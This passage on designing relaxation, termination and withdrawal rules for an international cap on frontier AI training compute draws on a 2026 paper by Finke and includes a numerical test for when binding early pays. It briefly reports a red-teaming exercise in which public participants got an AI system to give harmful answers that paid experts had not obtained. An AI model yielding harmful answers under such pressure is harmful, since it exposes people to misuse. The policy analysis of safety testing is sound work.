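The treaties in the table have rules for leaving, but none defines what its members must achieve before they can safely end it. The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers what such a rule could look like for a cap on training computation. The cap would rise once members met a "relaxation condition", and the agreement would end once they met a "termination condition".

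Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, that some weaker AI powers stay out, and that no member can switch off another's chips. He grades possible conditions mainly by whether they track the real danger, but also by whether members could verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have precedents.

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Has precedents |
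|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

An absence of incidents under the cap would be weak evidence that stronger models are safe, because people would be using older or weaker ones. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

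Progress in safety is the best guide to when to relax a treaty's cap, but it is also the hardest to define. Finke describes a test in which paid experts spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a cap on the basis of the first test would therefore have been premature.

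Finke therefore proposes to impose the cap first and define the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone agreements followed the opposite order, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for states to leave the limits until later.

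The proposal leaves open whether the cap should lapse or continue by default. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any member that wants to race can let the agreement lapse by refusing. If the cap continues until everyone agrees to lift it, any member can keep it in place after the danger has passed. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would reduce the problem but give that group great power over the rest.

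A member could also leave after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

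The reasoning assumes that members notice the construction at once. An outsider that converted an existing building, or hid the work for two months, would get a head start. Future data centres might also be built faster. If one member gave notice of withdrawal, all the others would learn that the cap was about to fail and might start preparing to race, even if the outsider never finished its project. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

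A cap may also need tightening long before it needs relaxing. Finke accepts that a fixed cap would not stop AI from improving, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. An agreement that allowed the cap only to be raised would therefore restrict AI less over time, even if its text stayed the same.

Treaty members could relax a ban on heritable editing one disease at a time, judging each use separately, as the international commission of 2020 did. They could restore the ban if the first children fell ill, but they could not undo the harm to those children.

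### A simple test of timing

States can compare what an early treaty would prevent with what it would cost. Binding early pays if:

risk of disaster × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > benefits given up

Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 20. A treaty that removes a quarter of the risk is worth 5, and one that removes a tenth is worth 2. If either treaty would mean giving up benefits worth 4, states should sign the stronger one and refuse the weaker one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values for AI or heritable editing.

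This comparison should count only the harm that waiting would allow. If states could still reach an adequate treaty after a small accident, acting early would protect them only until then. The comparison should include the whole risk if the first accident could be so catastrophic that it leaves no chance for a later treaty, as Scher and colleagues fear.

How much of the risk a treaty removes depends on who joins, whether inspectors can detect cheating, and whether members punish it. An easy exit limits the harm from a mistaken treaty, but it can also make a treaty less effective, because members may leave when the danger is real.

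A treaty on heritable editing might pass the test even if it removed only a small part of the risk, because restraint would mean giving up few benefits. If the benefits given up in the example were worth 1 instead of 4, a treaty would break even by removing a twentieth of the risk. For frontier AI, the possible loss and the benefits given up are both very large, and experts disagree widely about the risk. If the risk in the example were 0.2% instead of 2%, even a treaty that removed all of it would be worth only 2, half the value of the benefits given up.
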